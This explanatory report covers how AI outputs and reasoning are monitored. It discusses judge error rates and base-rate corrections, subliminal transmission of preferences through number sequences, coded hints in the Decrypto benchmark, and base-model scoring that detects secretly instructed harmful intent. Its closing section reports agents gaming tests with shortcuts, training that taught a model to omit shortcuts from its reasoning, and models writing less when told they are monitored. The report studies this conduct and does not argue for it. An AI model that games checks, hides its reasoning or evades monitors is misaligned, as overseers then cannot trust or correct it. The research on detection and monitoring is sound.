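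Pooled flags can also yield an estimate of how common manipulation is. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for a judge's known error rates, where F is the share of outputs flagged:

prevalence = (F − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

If GPT-5.4 flagged 22.6% of an assistant's outputs, the estimated prevalence of harm would be (0.226 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.27 − 0.10) = 20%. When harm is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. If the model flagged 10.6% of outputs, the estimate would be about 1%, but it would fall below zero if the true FPR were 11% instead of 10%. Dobi and colleagues therefore choose prompts that keep the FPR very low, and they measure the error rates on human-labelled samples.

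Those samples have to come from the monitor's own traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of one collection of ordinary prompts, and the same monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that precision depends as much on the mix of harmless cases as on prevalence. If the judge gives scores, operators can set the threshold to keep false alarms at a chosen level, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) did for monitors that look for mistakes in mathematical solutions. Telling the judge that manipulation is rare is less dependable, since most of the assistant models Laubrock tested overreacted to a stated base rate.

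The precision a monitor needs depends on what happens after it flags something. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), a flag only made a model reconsider a step in its reasoning. In some settings, such a monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve the results. Blocking an answer or accusing a company of manipulation requires much stronger evidence, so a person should review the flag first.

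At five minutes per flag, people would need about 89 hours to check GPT-5.4's 1,063 flags from 10,000 outputs, and they would find 73 manipulative outputs. Prompting a second judge with a specific question about the reason for each flag could reduce this work. If the first judge had GPT-5.4's error rates for open-ended prompts, the second had its error rates for specific prompts, and their errors were independent, about 169 flags would remain and 60 of them would be correct. The actual improvement would be smaller, because an answer that misleads one judge will often mislead the other.

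Reviewing flagged outputs also can't show what the monitor missed, and random checks of unflagged outputs find few misses when manipulation is rare. Operators can learn more by adding outputs they know are manipulative and counting how many the monitor flags.

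## Signals in AI text that an ordinary reading does not reveal

An AI system's text can carry information that even a well-informed reader would not notice. For example, a model instructed to love owls writes number sequences that look random but can pass that preference to another model trained on them. Researchers can detect some of these signals by calculating how probable a text is under different descriptions of its author. This method doesn't help when a model leaves something out of its written reasoning, which newer models can do more easily.

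### Codes and statistical traces

Anyone who learns what neo-Nazis mean by "88" can read the code, but a statistical trace has no meaning to learn. Suppose a model writes 417 in 1.2% of its number sequences when its instructions mention owls and in 1.0% when they don't. Nobody chose 417 to stand for owls, and one sequence containing it is almost no evidence that the instructions mentioned owls. An analyst would need tens of thousands of sequences to detect the difference.

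A glossary helps a monitor with codes but not with traces. Traces can also mislead. With the synthetic sarcasm that Mahato and colleagues studied, models apparently relied on how predictable the text was rather than what it meant.

### Intercepting hints between two models

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests how well models send and intercept coded messages in a version of the board game Decrypto. An encoder sends hints to a decoder while an interceptor tries to work out what the hints mean.

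The encoder and decoder share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, the encoder receives a three-digit code and gives one public hint per digit. For 2-3-4, the hints might be "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The decoder and the interceptor guess the code separately, and then everyone sees the answer. The interceptor never sees the keywords but learns which hint went with which digit. If "lightning" and "Zeus" both stood for 3, another hint about storms probably does too. The interceptor wins by guessing two codes correctly, or if the decoder gets two wrong. The encoder and decoder win if neither happens within eight turns.

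Lupu and colleagues found that models were much weaker at giving hints than at intercepting them, and that the interceptor usually won more often than the other side. Luck can't explain much of this, because an interceptor picking at random from the unused codes would guess two correctly in eight turns only about 6% of the time. But the interceptor's win rate also includes games in which the decoder misunderstood the hints, so it overstates how often interception worked.

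Simple programs also played the game, each choosing hints from words close to the keyword in its own table of word associations. Hints drawn only from the closest words were easy to intercept. With more distant words, two programs that shared a table still understood each other, while programs with different tables mostly did not. Two copies of the same language model might likewise share associations that a monitor built on another model lacks. However, the language models in the experiment played worse than both these programs and people.

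Interception is also easier in the game than in real monitoring. The interceptor knows that there is a code, while a monitor reading messages between two AI agents may not. The interceptor also learns the answer after every turn, and the rules require hints to rely on public information, which rules out private codes.

### How a preference passes through numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up another model's preference from text that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain, the experiment has four steps:

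1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love an animal such as owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student may then name the teacher's animal more often than before. The instruction about owls slightly changes the probability of everything the teacher writes, including numbers. Cloud and colleagues argue that if the student began as a copy of the same model, learning to reproduce those probabilities also makes it more like the teacher in other ways.

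Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the order of the numbers matters. They counted how often a teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any message in the order. In three versions of the small model Pythia, the random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In four OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal in those models must depend on something else, such as how each number relates to the ones before it.

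Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the student's general instructions. For example, training raised the share of one student's answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50%, but the share fell to 13% when the researchers removed the default instructions the student had seen in training. But Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all of Pythia's parameters, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

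They also found some transfer between different models, where Cloud and colleagues had found it weak or absent. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group whose teachers lacked the preference. These students' typical gain was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% of students exceeded the whole comparison group, with a typical gain of 2.5 points.

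An auditor could try to expose a model's hidden preference by training a second model, the student, on its output and then questioning the student, but the student's answers may suggest the wrong preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher model told to prefer emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 75% of 900 comparisons involving colours, animals and cities, some other answer gained more probability than the one the teacher preferred.

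### Scoring text with a base model

A faster approach needs no training. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) uses a base model, one not yet trained as an assistant, to test which of two descriptions of an assistant makes that assistant's answers more probable.

Amram secretly instructed Olmo 3 Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, to want to harm the user but to act "helpful, harmless, and honest" because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model gave short answers to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives you $20 too much in change. Amram removed answers that contained words such as "harm" or "secret", or that a judge built on the same model flagged as harmful or odd.

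The base model receives a transcript that begins with a description of the assistant, followed by the question and the answer. One description says that the assistant secretly wants to harm the user, and the other only that it reads messages and replies. For each answer, Amram calculates the log-likelihood ratio:

ratio = log P(answer | harm description) − log P(answer | neutral description)

A log ratio of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as probable under the harm description, and a log ratio of zero means it is equally probable under both descriptions. Amram then adds the log ratios of 30 answers to different questions. A high total suggests that the assistant had the harmful instruction.

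This resembles McCready's calculation for dog whistles, in which a listener compares how often people with different personas would write "big pharma". Here the base model estimates how likely each persona would be to write the whole answer. Amram speculates that a model told to hide malice may imitate the style of similar characters in its training text, and that a base model has also learned to predict that style.

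One answer is weak evidence. For the harm instruction against no instruction, the AUC from a single answer was only 0.62, but it rose to 0.94 with 30. This is about what one would expect if each answer added independent evidence. If the ratios follow bell curves of equal width, then:

z(AUC from k answers) = √k × z(AUC from one answer)

For 30 answers, this gives 5.48 × 0.31 ≈ 1.67, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.95.

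For comparison, Amram showed both possible instructions to GPT-4.1 and to the model that had written the answers, asked them which instruction had prompted each answer, and added up their scores in the same way. The table gives AUCs from 30 answers or number sequences.

| | Base model | The two prompted judges |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: secret harm or no instruction | 0.94 | 0.48 and 0.36 |
| Answers: secret harm or secret friendship | 0.88 | 0.64 at best |
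| Numbers: owls or trains | 0.96 | 0.68 and 0.61 |
| Numbers: owls or eagles | 0.84 | 0.76 and 0.77 |
| Numbers: owls or no instruction | 0.70 | 0.21 and 0.02 |
| Numbers: secret harm or secret friendship | 0.52 | 0.45 and 0.33 |

On the harm instruction, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance and the other judge did worse, although both were given the instructions to choose between. Neither is among the strongest current models, so a newer judge might do better. GPT-4.1 caught most of the manipulative answers in the test by Srivastav and colleagues, but a person could see the manipulation in those. In Amram's examples, by contrast, both the "harm" and the "friendship" model give ordinary advice about a classmate who did too little work.

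Adding up many weak judgements can amplify a small bias, as the very low scores on owls or no instruction show. The judge with an AUC of 0.02 had a small but consistent bias towards the wrong answer, and combining 30 sequences made it almost always wrong. The base model's method has the same weakness if a description fits the wrong assistant slightly better.

The base model also failed to distinguish secret harm from secret friendship in number sequences. For answers in words, the base model doesn't have to come from the same developer as the model under investigation. Qwen's base model scored 0.82 at distinguishing answers Olmo gave under the harm instruction from those it gave with no instruction. Qwen's assistant model, given the exact instructions and scored by its probabilities, reached only 0.61.

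### What an auditor could conclude

A high score shows that the assistant's answers resemble those of a model with a certain instruction, but it doesn't show that the assistant causes harm. When Amram gave the Olmo model prompts that made harm easy, such as a trusting user asking what to do with savings, a judge found 5.8% of its answers harmful both with and without the secret instruction.

Amram also tried a vaguer description: the assistant had a hidden intention and would never reveal it. This description detected the harm instruction as well as the specific one did. But it also separated answers by the model that openly loved owls from answers by a model with no instruction, with an AUC of 1.00, so it was mainly detecting that the model had some instruction. Companies routinely give their assistants instructions about tone and products, so an auditor who used the vague description might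 flag many ordinary assistants.

The auditor thus needs specific hypotheses in advance. When Amram offered six possible instructions, the base model used 30 answers to identify the right instruction 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The list also has to leave out a plain description of a helpful, honest assistant, because the base model assigns almost any assistant's answers the highest probability under that description. The method can also weaken when the descriptions match the hidden instructions less closely. The AUC for telling owls from trains fell to between 0.59 and 0.77 when Amram gave Olmo shorter or milder versions of the instructions but kept the original descriptions.

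An AUC of 0.94 still leaves many errors when hidden intentions are rare. If the totals follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary assistants would catch about 45% of those with the harm instruction. If one assistant in 100 had such an instruction, about 31% of the flags would be correct. If there were 100 answers per assistant instead of 30, and each extra answer added as much evidence as the earlier ones, the method would catch about 95%, and 49% of the flags would be correct. An auditor can easily collect more answers from an assistant, but a monitor that has to judge a single message cannot.

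All of Amram's experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, and a prompt supplied their hidden intentions. The same method might not detect an intention that developers or attackers had trained into a model. One encouraging result is that traces of a prompted intention can pass through training. Amram trained student models on the answers of the secret-harm model. These students behaved no worse than others, but the base model could still distinguish their answers from those of students whose teacher had no instruction, with an AUC of 0.94.

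### Silence and coded wording in reasoning text

Monitors can also look for signs of misconduct in an AI system's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect such signs on hard tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next piece of text, so it has to work through a long chain of reasoning in the text.

Suppose an AI agent has to repair a calendar program, but the test checks only one date. The agent makes the program return the right answer for that date and leaves the fault in place. In its reasoning, it might write that it is taking a shortcut, or it might call the shortcut "the birthday method". A monitor could learn what that phrase means by comparing the agent's reasoning with its code changes over many tasks. But if the agent never mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, the monitor has nothing to decode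 and must examine the program itself. OpenAI also distinguishes between information missing from the reasoning and information that is present but that the monitor can't understand.

Training can accidentally teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

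If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the figures for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 112 | 459 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |

A monitor that counted only shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would report a 10% improvement, even though the actual number of shortcuts rose by a quarter. The use of related words fell by 61%, much more than the number of mentioned shortcuts did. The model may have discussed its shortcuts more briefly or in different terms, so the 61% drop alone doesn't show how often it stopped mentioning them. Google's analysis could also have counted some shortcuts as unmentioned because it didn't recognise the wording.

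This was a small run, not part of any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Unlike people who change their wording on purpose to avoid moderation, a model can learn to stop mentioning something simply because training rewards the omission.

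Ordinary training does not necessarily have this effect. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not make monitoring much harder. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, found in more recent tests that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

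Models can now do more without writing down their working. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but they suggest that the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* applies only to harder tasks than before.

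In AISI's tests, newer models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers instruct them to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being asked. They measure only omission, so they are not evidence that models are getting better at using private codes.

A model's awareness of being monitored can also affect what it writes. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, so its behaviour there may not show how it behaves in ordinary use. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.
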